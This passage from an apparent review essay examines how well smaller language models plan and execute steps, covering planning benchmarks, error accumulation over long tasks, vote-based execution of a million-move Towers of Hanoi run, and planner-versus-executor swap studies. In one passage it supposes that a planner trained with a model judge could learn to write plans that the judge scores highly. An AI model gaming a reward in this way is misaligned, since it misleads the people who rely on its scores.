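La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested some smaller recent models alongside larger ones. Besides PlanBench, they used Natural Plan, a benchmark closer to everyday tasks. Its three parts are finding a meeting time that fits several calendars, planning a day of travel to meet friends who are free only at certain times, and arranging a trip between cities with limited direct flights. The table gives success rates in percent for models working without extra software. The PlanBench column is an average over four sets of problems, including disguised Blocksworld.

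| Model | PlanBench | Calendars | Meetings | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6 | 88.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8 | 82.9 | 85.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6 | 93.0 | 84.4 | 98.4 |

On PlanBench, GPT-5-mini did far better than GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model from the same company. This isn't enough to conclude that the smaller model plans better, because the models may have reasoned for different lengths of time before answering, which matters a great deal on these problems. GPT-5-mini also judged the plans by comparing each one with a reference answer, and this method can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. Repeated judgements of the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by 6.8 points on average and by 12 at most, so random variation in the judging can't explain the gap, but a consistent bias might. Gemini 3 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, scored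 97% on disguised Blocksworld. Even with some doubt about the judging, that is far above the large models of 2024, which scored under 5%.

The trip scores are also hard to interpret. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 usually counted it only in the city of departure, so a model could plan the trip sensibly and still be marked wrong. The meetings test has no known fault of this kind, and GPT-5 did much better on it than GPT-5-mini, although the two were about equal on calendars. La Malfa and colleagues point out that the Natural Plan tasks are closer to satisfying a set of constraints than to planning a long sequence of actions. That may make them more like scheduling subtasks, but they still don't require a model to split a task into parts.

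On hard Sokoban problems with a corridor 90 to 100 squares long, GPT-5 succeeded 34% of the time, GPT-5-mini about 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78%. La Malfa and colleagues calculated the GPT-5-mini figure by averaging results from an earlier study. So larger models often do better than smaller ones in the same family, but differences between families can be greater.

A smaller model may also be better at describing a planning problem than at solving it. When GPT-5-mini wrote a formal description and a conventional planning program found the plan, its PlanBench average rose from 76.6% to 91.6%.

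### Two planning abilities

A single benchmark score may not show which part of planning a weak model finds difficult. A study by Huang and colleagues, published in July 2026, examines this most closely and finds that the scores reflect two separate abilities. It tested open models from three families, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions both directly and with step-by-step reasoning, and most also worked with files where they could record their search.

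The researchers call the two abilities operational reasoning, which concerns single actions, and structural enumeration, which concerns what can be reached and what every route to the goal must include. The table shows how six of the eight question types relate to these abilities and gives Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on each when it reasoned step by step.

| What the model must do | Main source of difficulty | Accuracy (%) |
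|---|---|---|
| Find the first invalid step in a plan | Operational | 93.1 |
| Say what an action changes | Operational | 76.2 |
| List every action possible now | Operational, but also structural | 39.2 |
| Say which facts can become true | Structural | 56.9 |
| Name a fact that every successful plan must make true | Structural | 53.8 |
| Name an action that can never become possible | Structural | 6.9 |

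In one of the remaining two types, the model chooses the next action towards a goal, which draws somewhat on both abilities. In the other, it removes unnecessary steps from a plan, which was the easiest task overall.

The abilities come from a statistical model first developed for educational tests. It gives each language model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and estimates the chance of a correct answer from the difference between them. Huang and colleagues tried versions with one to four abilities. Their preferred version has two, and gives the chance of a correct answer as

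p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, a weakness in either one limits the result. A model with a 0.99 chance on the operational part and 0.2 on the structural part succeeds about 20% of the time. Adding the abilities together, so that one could compensate for the other, fitted the data worse.

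The two-ability version predicted answers held back from the fitting slightly better than the one-ability version, with 86.1% correct compared with 84.7%. A four-ability version reached 86.3% but needed twice as many adjustable numbers as the two-ability version. The paper also acknowledges that the way the benchmark divides its questions into types may have helped produce the two abilities.

The table gives the estimated effects of model size and reasoning on each ability, on the statistical model's scale. The size row shows the gain for the same proportional increase in parameters, and the other rows compare each method with answering directly.

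| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Search recorded in files | +1.97 | −1.19 |

On these estimates, larger models and longer reasoning improve a model's grasp of individual actions but hardly help it understand the structure of the whole problem. If so, a larger planner might be no better than a small one at the part of planning most like splitting a task. Larger models can still score higher on the structural questions, however. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% on which facts can become true and 53.8% on which facts every plan must make true, compared with an average of about 29% on each. The statistical model can attribute such gains to operational reasoning because every question needs some operational and some structural ability. Scores on the hardest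 structural questions were also too close to zero to show much about gradual progress, and the study included no model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Further experiments looked for where models go wrong on the structural questions. Qwen3.5-27B was much better at using a correct list of reachable facts than at producing one. When researchers gave it a complete and correct list, its accuracy at identifying which facts can become true rose to 70.0%, but with a partial list it fell to 36.9%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because the program misrepresented the problem. Across all eight question types, it answered correctly whenever its program produced the right list. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern.

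They were also much better at recognising an answer than at finding it. For naming a fact that every plan must make true, average accuracy was 24.5% when models had to write the answer and about 77% when they could choose from options. Guessing explains some of that difference, but the options also give models candidate answers that they would otherwise have to find. *ACPBench* (2024), the benchmark's easier predecessor, uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A model with 8 billion parameters performed on a par with large models there after training on these tasks. That is encouraging for small models, but a planner that has to split a task gets no list of possible splits to choose from.

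### Planning a word ahead

"Planning" can also mean something a model does internally, without writing it out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied whether models prepare for a word before they write it. For example, given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that expects to write "accountant" should first write "an". Of five Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Switching off the internal features that represented the coming word made the correct article less likely, so those features were at least partly responsible for the choice. On rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom prepared far ahead. This ability grew with model size, but it concerns the next few words, and a model could have it without being able to divide a task.

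### From a valid plan to a usable split

In these benchmarks, the problem supplies the list of actions, and an action always works if its preconditions hold. A planner that delegates has to invent the subtasks and judge whether the executor can do them. Suppose a company asks it to find out why customers are leaving. The planner would have to come up with a subtask, such as comparing complaints from before and after a price rise, and judge whether a small model could do it reliably. A model could score perfectly on Blocksworld without doing either.

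A low score doesn't show that a model splits tasks badly, either. To write a valid plan, the model has to keep track of the state after every action, which is much like carrying out the plan. Small error rates add up over many steps, so a long plan can fail even if the general approach is right. When a model delegates, an executor can look at the real state of the task instead of relying on the model to track it. Text-davinci-002 solved only 6.8% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, yet it split every word list correctly in Zhou and colleagues' test. GPT-3.5 solved none of Corrêa and colleagues' 360 problems, but it was the better planner in Wu and colleagues' comparison. These examples show that a model can score near zero on planning problems and still produce splits that an executor can use. However, both splitting tasks were much simpler than the planning problems, so the examples don't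 show that a poor classical planner can split hard tasks.

High scores can mislead in a similar way. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the goal arrangement. This method works for any arrangement, so the model doesn't need to find a new way to divide each problem. It mostly has to carry out many steps carefully, and models can make mistakes at that even with the right procedure.

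The benchmarks are more informative about whether a planner notices that subtasks interfere with each other. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish knowing the general steps of a task from assembling them into a plan that will run. They argue that many reports of planning ability show only that a model knows the general steps, as when it produces a sensible-looking wedding plan that nobody tries to carry out. That knowledge may sometimes be enough for delegation, because capable executors can fill in the details when the subtasks are independent, as with looking up two footballers' ages. But in the three-block problem, executors that each saw only their own part of the goal would undo one another's work, however capable they were.

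Huang and colleagues asked models about facts that every successful plan must make true. These questions come closest to testing this part of splitting, because such facts are natural places to divide a task. In the three-block problem, one such fact is "nothing is on top of A". Qwen3.5-27B could name a fact of this kind only about half the time, even with the rules written out in full.

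## How well do weaker models carry out steps when the plan is given to them?

Planning benchmarks grade a plan without anyone carrying it out. To test execution alone, researchers give the model a correct plan and all the facts it needs, so any mistakes must come from carrying out the steps.

### Adding numbers from a list

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task for such a test. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The words serve as the plan, and the dictionary provides the knowledge needed to carry it out.

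The main experiment tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models weren't allowed to write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but by the 15th turn even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no planning or extra knowledge.

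Small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon length as the number of steps at which its chance of an error-free run drops below 50%. If the model gets every step right with the same probability p, its chance of completing k steps without an error is p^k, so its horizon is about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99%, and 693 at 99.9%. Models with 99% and 99.9% accuracy would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

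Some of the smaller models' errors had little to do with arithmetic. Qwen3-8B often made format errors by writing a whole sum, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total was allowed, apparently because it had no other space for working. For most models, format errors affected around a tenth of answers or fewer, so they don't explain the overall pattern.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy fell as the runs went on, although the formula assumes that a model is as accurate on the hundredth step as on the first. Two possible reasons are that the text in front of the model gets longer and that it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some right and some wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

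With a completely correct history, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank with model size and had almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, and increasing model size didn't reduce this second effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They think it happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

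The Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when all their earlier answers were wrong, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting didn't remove the effect in the Gemma models. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals didn't remove it either, because rechecking used up the available space and introduced new mistakes.

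Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits the adding task, where only the latest total matters. It is also a reason to delegate steps to separate executors, because an executor that starts with a clean prompt can't copy the previous executor's mistakes unless the planner passes them on.

Further tests showed that most of the difficulty lay in keeping track of the current state while carrying out the operations. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers, and also when they only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers directly but had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined.

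Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. When the prompt listed several words at once, DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add over 100. Among the strongest models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. The gap between strong and weak models at carrying out steps therefore depends heavily on whether they may reason first, and a test that forbids reasoning will make a small reasoning model look worse than it would be in use.

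It's unclear how far self-conditioning explains failures on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shopping site) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They warn that these judgements are subjective, since it is often hard to say whether a particular step was a mistake.

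### Giving a model the algorithm

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable length, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at around eight, and their accuracy fell to zero on larger puzzles.

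Shojaee and colleagues gave models an algorithm for solving a puzzle, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy did not improve, and the models failed at roughly the same length as without it. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of counters. The researchers found this surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than following one. They concluded that reasoning models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps.

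The result drew a good deal of criticism. Sinha and colleagues argue that it shows a failure to execute rather than a failure to reason, since the models follow the right procedure for many moves before making a mistake. The Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, so the models very plausibly know the procedure already, in which case giving it to them can't help much. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much a plan would help on a task the model doesn't know how to approach.

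Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, also objects that the models' output was limited to 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete answer fits only up to 12 or 13 disks. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop early to avoid a long answer. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there. That would be a reasonable reply to a person who wanted to understand the puzzle, but it would leave the subtask unfinished if a planner needed all the moves.

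Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, though there were few trials. This supports the view that the models knew the method but had trouble carrying it out move by move. It also suggests that, for some subtasks, the executor could write a program to do the repetitive steps instead of working through them itself.

A third objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people in a small boat. According to Lawsen, the versions with six or more pairs had no solution, so no model could have passed them. The objection is sound, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a version with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. It made about 100 correct moves in a row on the Towers of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty,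 because each Hanoi move follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require a search among possible moves. The River Crossing failures may reflect a weakness in planning, even though the Hanoi failures look like a weakness in execution.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used a much longer version of the Towers of Hanoi, with 20 disks and 1,048,575 required moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering, completed it without a wrong move.

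Their software called the model separately for each move instead of asking for the whole list at once. Every prompt contained the rules, the current position of the disks, the previous move and a two-part procedure. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software put these into the next prompt. No prompt contained the long history that had caused trouble in Sinha and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the amount of text a model must read at once, and this system is an extreme example of that difference.

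Single calls would still not have been reliable enough. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 1,000 errors over a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had the model answer each step several times and accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that the right one wins is

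p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The chance of getting all s steps of a task right is this number raised to the power s. The table uses this formula to show the lead needed for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

| Accuracy of a single answer | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

In theory, a model that is 90% accurate on each step can finish a million steps without a mistake, with a little over three times as many calls as a 99.9% accurate model needs. If the weaker model costs a tenth as much per call, it costs less overall. The required lead in votes grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. But the method needs the right answer to be the most common one. If accuracy is below 50% in this worst case, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to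 win.

Voting makes weaker models more useful for carrying out steps than their single answers would suggest. In Meyerson and colleagues' Towers of Hanoi trials, relatively small models without extended reasoning had error rates per step comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, and these rates stayed stable as disks were added. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1-mini would be the cheapest proprietary model for the full puzzle and that gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, would be cheaper still. They chose GPT-4.1-mini because its online service was more dependable. The model with the lowest price per token was not the cheapest overall, because a model that makes more errors needs more votes.

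The formula assumes that repeated answers fail independently, which was mostly true. On one step, however, the model repeatedly read a stack of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The right answer still won, but only after 18 votes. If most of the answers had contained that misreading, more votes would not have corrected it.

Meyerson and colleagues reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about one in ten of those over roughly 700 tokens. A long answer to such a simple question usually meant the model had become confused. This check is useful because software can apply it without having the right answer, though it would work less well on subtasks that sometimes need a long answer.

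Sinha and colleagues found that voting hardly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on their adding task, even when the votes used as many tokens as written reasoning would have. Voting probably helped more in the Hanoi system because of how each step was set up. In the adding task, the model produced all the votes in a turn from the same history, including any earlier mistakes, and had no room to reason. In the Hanoi system, every prompt was short and the model could write out its working, so most individual votes were right.

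### Who split the million steps?

People did nearly all the planning in this experiment. Meyerson and colleagues made each step one move, wrote the procedure into every prompt and programmed the loop that connects the steps. They did this to test execution separately from what they call insight. As with Ought's human-written recipes, the success is evidence only about execution. It shows that a small model can carry out a very long plan if somebody has already divided it into tiny steps.

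The model might have managed the planning for this puzzle too. When Meyerson and colleagues left out the procedure, models most often suggested the same one the researchers had used. But the puzzle is well known, and its solution is so regular that a few lines of code can produce every move. A company dividing a product launch into a million small steps would have no such rule to copy, and finding the steps could be harder than doing them. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that systems like theirs might eventually solve problems on the scale of whole organisations, but they acknowledge that this depends on whether important problems can be divided into such small steps and whether anyone can find the division.

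They also ran a small test in which GPT-4.1-mini did the splitting. The task was to multiply two large numbers. One group of calls proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and another group voted on the proposals. The system then treated each part in the same way, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, well above what the model managed alone. In this test, a small model both planned and executed the task. However, schools teach people how to break up a multiplication, and the model will have seen many examples, so the test doesn't go far beyond the familiar patterns that helped models in the prompting experiments.

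### Keeping to a plan in a changing environment

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that are less predictable than puzzles, which have fixed rules and no unexpected events. The tasks came from ALFWorld, two benchmarks about using websites (WebArena and Mind2Web), and SWE-bench Verified, where the model tries to fix real software bugs. In each run, the same model wrote the plan and carried it out, so these tests measure whether a model follows its own plan, not one it was given.

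In the basic version, the model had its plan in the prompt but chose one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next. A program then checked whether its actions included every step of the plan in the right order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed this check.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
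| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Models followed short plans much more often than long ones. On WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B followed 59% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with more than ten. Some of this decline comes from the measure itself, because skipping one step counts as not following the plan, and a long plan has more steps to skip. A model may also be right to leave the plan when a web page doesn't match what the plan described.

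Oota and colleagues then made the software enforce the plan. The model first chose one of four planning modes, and each mode had its own executor.

- The predefined mode is static planning, with no changes allowed along the way.
- The sequential mode is a form of interleaved planning, in which the model can revise the remaining steps as it goes.
- In the hierarchical mode, a coordinating model divides the task into subgoals and passes them to workers.
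- The search mode tries several plans and keeps the best result, as judged against a set of criteria.

Compared with the basic version, these executors raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The models did not change, so the whole improvement came from the software. However, better plan-following may explain only part of it. Search did best on ALFWorld, and it tries several plans, so a bad one matters less.

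The models were worse at choosing a mode. For every combination of model and benchmark, their choices led to lower success than always using the single best mode. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could know the best mode without first running all four. Adding examples of good choices to the prompt helped in some cases, by 0.4 to 16 percentage points. Choosing a mode is a planning decision, so this fits the view that software can support execution more easily than it can replace judgement about how to approach a task.

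### When a weaker executor is enough

The size of each step matters more than the length of the whole task. Suppose a model gets 99% of single moves right and has to produce several moves per call. Two votes then agree only if their whole sequences match, which becomes less likely with every extra move. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, the million-move puzzle would cost about twice as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and over 100 times as much with 500. For a weaker model with a higher error rate, the cost would rise this sharply at fewer moves per call, so it needs smaller steps.

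Voting also requires answers that software can compare. It works for Hanoi moves because correct answers are identical, but two good summaries of customer complaints will differ in almost every sentence. Another model could judge whether the summaries mean the same thing, but it would make some errors. If a subtask has an outside test, such as whether a program runs or a total is correct, the system can catch a weak executor's mistakes without voting.

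Even a short, clear step may need a skill that the executor lacks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks that a model completes by typing commands into a computer. In results collected in *ANTE* (2026), Qwen3-8B completed 1.6% of them, while a version trained on examples of such work completed 13.0%. Similar training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 4.3% to 20.2%. These are whole tasks, so the scores include planning, and the groups that reported them did not all test in the same way. Still, the improvements are large enough to suggest that an untrained small model fails here partly because it is inexperienced with the tools rather than because it is small. A developer who gives a small model one narrow job can train it for that job, as Cai and colleagues did with their 1.7-billion-parameter search executor.

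The remaining difficulty is giving the executor enough information. Each Hanoi prompt contained everything the model needed for its move, but few real subtasks are so self-contained. An executor asked to change one function in a large program may need to know which other parts of the program use it. If the planner leaves that out, the executor can follow its instructions perfectly and still break something. Weaker models can carry out steps when they are small, complete and easy to check, and the planner has to do almost all the work of making them so.

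## Which role gains more from a stronger model, the planner or the executor?

A developer who can afford only one strong model must choose which role gets it. Several studies from 2026 have tested this choice with swap experiments or similar tests. Most found that a stronger model helps more as the planner, though by very different margins. The only study that tried every pairing of its models found the opposite.

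### Answering questions by searching

Cai and colleagues found the widest margin in favor of a stronger planner. Their system has a planner, executors that search documents, and a fixed model that writes the answer. Four of their five question sets require combining several facts, and the fifth, PopQA, asks for single facts. They removed 256 of the 4,125 questions because the planner answered them without searching, and ran the remaining 3,869 four times each. The planner could send out up to four rounds of sub-queries, reading the executors' reports between rounds, and each executor had at most three turns. The table shows how often the final answer exactly matched the reference answer.

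| Planner | Executor | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.77 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash has about 167 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B. Using it as the planner added 11.3 points, and also using it as the executor added only 2.6 more.

The strong planner helped most on questions that had to be split into the most parts. On a second measure, in which a model judged whether answers had the right meaning, it added between 15 and 20 points on each of the four multi-fact sets but only 7 on PopQA. If the strong planner did nothing more than, say, word searches better, it should have helped about as much on PopQA.

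In one example, a bad split led to a wrong answer even though every search result was right. The question asked for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner, the first sub-query asked who Hugh's father was, and the executor found Alexander Montgomerie. The second asked for Alexander's mother, and the executor correctly found Margaret Montgomerie. With Qwen3-1.7B as planner, the first sub-query asked for Hugh's mother instead, and the same small executor correctly found Anne Livingstone. The planner then asked for Anne's parents, and the system answered "Helenor Hay", who would be Hugh's maternal grandmother.

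Cai and colleagues conclude that good execution can't rescue a plan like this. That is true of their system, because the executor never sees the original question and so can't notice that the planner asked about the wrong side of the family. An executor that saw the question might well have objected. The planner also had a chance to catch the mistake when the first report came back, and the answer writer had another. Cai and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate their point and didn't count how often such errors occur.

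### How far the result depends on the strongest model

Upgrading the planner produced a gain more than four times as large as upgrading the executor, but this ratio depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Cai and colleagues also tested each model in both roles at once, so we can calculate the gains in two stages for the models in between. The table shows the gain from replacing the planner when Qwen3-1.7B fills both roles, and then the further gain from replacing the executor with the same new model.

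| Replacement model | Gain from new planner | Further gain from new executor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.4 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | +6.1 | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.3 | +2.6 |

Up to 14 billion parameters, the two roles gain about equally from a stronger model. The planner gains more only with the two largest models. The order of the stages probably raises the executor's gain a little, since a better executor is worth more once the plan is better, but the table still doesn't support a general rule that only planners need a strong model. It seems more likely that a medium-sized model is already close to the best an executor can do, while planning keeps improving with stronger models.

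A score for the missing pairing, a weak planner with a strong executor, is unlikely to overturn the result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two roles would matter equally on average only if a strong executor raised the weak planner's score from 27.86% to 39.18%, which seems implausible because the executor sees only the sub-queries.

A more serious problem is that the strong planner could already answer many of the questions without searching. Cai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.65% correctly without search, almost as many as the 37.24% it got when it searched and answered by itself. Qwen3-32B got 18.58% without search. The prompt told planners not to put guesses or candidate answers in their sub-queries, which limits how much they can pass on directly. But a planner that can already answer a question can still use that knowledge to choose which leads to follow and to spot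 reports that look wrong. Some of the 11.3 points may therefore reflect knowledge of these particular questions rather than skill at splitting them, and that part of the advantage would disappear on questions about, for example, a company's private documents.

### What the small executor was missing

A clear weakness of the untrained 1.7B executor was that it almost never searched twice. During training-data collection, it made a second search in 11 of 6,348 subtasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model doing the same job, searched at least twice in about 40% of them. If the first search returned the wrong documents, the small model just reported what it had.

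Cai and colleagues trained the small model to search again when necessary. They collected successful one-search runs from both the small model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so that the small model would keep what it could already do. They then added runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched twice, but only if it had failed when limited to one search. This filter kept the small model from learning to repeat searches needlessly. The training set had just 2,168 examples.

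With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as planner, the trained executor scored 41.81%, about the same as the 41.77% DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored as executor, and used 37% fewer tokens. It also matched the large executor when GLM-5.1 was the planner. So the modest gain from a larger executor seems to have come mostly from a single behavior that a small model could learn with little training.

Cai and colleagues also tried an existing 8B model that had been trained for a different job, answering whole questions by searching, and it worked less well as an executor. Its exact-match score was good (41.51%), but it scored lowest of all the executors when a model judged the meaning of the answers. It also used 2.2 times as many tokens as the trained 1.7B model. They think it treated each sub-query as a new question to plan for, which is useful when an agent works alone but wastes tokens in an executor.

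### Operating websites

Operating a website is harder for the executor than looking up one fact, because it has to find the right button, menu or filter on a page that changes as it works. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a system with three roles on such tasks. (This is a different group from the one that compared GPT-3.5 and Vicuna.) At every step, the planner looks at the page, updates its plan and names the next subgoal. The actor, which is the executor here, turns the subgoal into a click or some typing. A memory manager supplies notes from earlier tasks that succeeded.

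The researchers enlarged one role at a time, using Qwen2.5-VL models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks came from Amazon, Google Maps and the recipe site Allrecipes. For each role, they fitted the line

y = α log(x) + β,

where y is the success rate in percent, x is the number of parameters in billions, and α measures how quickly success rises with size. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for.

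| Role enlarged | α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 16.0 | 0.82 |
| Actor | 12.0 | 0.76 |
| Memory manager | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| All three | 15.6 | 0.58 |

Enlarging the planner again helps most, but enlarging the actor alone gains three quarters as much. Wu, Zhu and colleagues stress that enlarging only the planner gains about as much as enlarging everything. The actor's gain deserves equal emphasis, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that execution needs little capacity.

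The fits are weak evidence in either direction. Each uses only four models, and Google hasn't published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its position on the line is a guess. Taken literally, the coefficients imply that success rises slightly faster if the actor and memory manager stay small, but this is more likely noise than a real effect.

A straight line also fits the combined data poorly. Averaged over the three sites, a team of 3B models succeeded on about 14% of tasks, a team of 7B models on about 48%, and a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro models on about 46%. Nearly all the improvement came between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Judging by the percentages, each site seems to have had only about 40 tasks, so one task changes a site's score by more than two points.

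Wu, Zhu and colleagues then trained only the planner, using outcome rewards, and left the other roles unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored each complete run as a failure, a partial success or a full success. The table gives average success, in percent, over nine groups of web tasks.

| Model | Team before training | After training the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.4 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.4 | 35.1 |
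| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.2 | 35.8 |

The two older models improved a lot, but the newest hardly improved. Perhaps it already planned about as well as a model can after this training, or something other than the planner limited its performance.

The researchers also compared training the planner with training the actor, on four sites. Training the planner averaged about 48%, training the actor 40%, and training one shared model for both roles 41%. Training the planner didn't come out ahead on every site. All three methods scored 58.5% on Google Maps, and the shared model did best on Coursera, a site for online courses. The researchers attribute the shared model's weaker overall result to learning two conflicting jobs at once.

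The judging makes the training gains harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave the rewards in training and also judged success on most of the test tasks. One of its criteria was whether the planner's steps formed a logical sequence, so a planner could have learned to write plans that this judge scores highly. The judge agreed exactly with human raters on 88.3% of a sample of 100 runs, so it can't have been far off. But the gains were smaller on the one group of tasks with reference answers. The score of the 3B model's team rose by 8 points and the 7B team's by 3, while the 8B team's fell by 3. Those tasks also came from a site outside the training set, which may explain some of the difference.

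### A weaker planner with a stronger executor

Unlike these two studies, *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) reports results for every pairing of planner and executor, using three models on tasks from WebArena. The researchers first ran five models without a separate planner, five times each, on 381 tasks and kept the 158 tasks on which all 25 attempts failed. The planner then received the goal and a screenshot of the first page and wrote a single static plan. The executor had up to 30 actions to carry out the plan and could not ask for a new one.

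The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one success in five runs, when the plan was an ordinary numbered list.

| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini executor | Qwen2.5-VL-72B executor | Gemini 2.5 Flash executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when either of the other models planned for it than when it planned for itself. Without a separate planner, Gemini succeeded on 30.7% of the full set of tasks, GPT-4.1-mini on 29.0% and Qwen on 23.5%. So Qwen wrote more useful lists for Gemini than Gemini wrote for itself, even though Qwen was clearly the weakest of the three by that measure.

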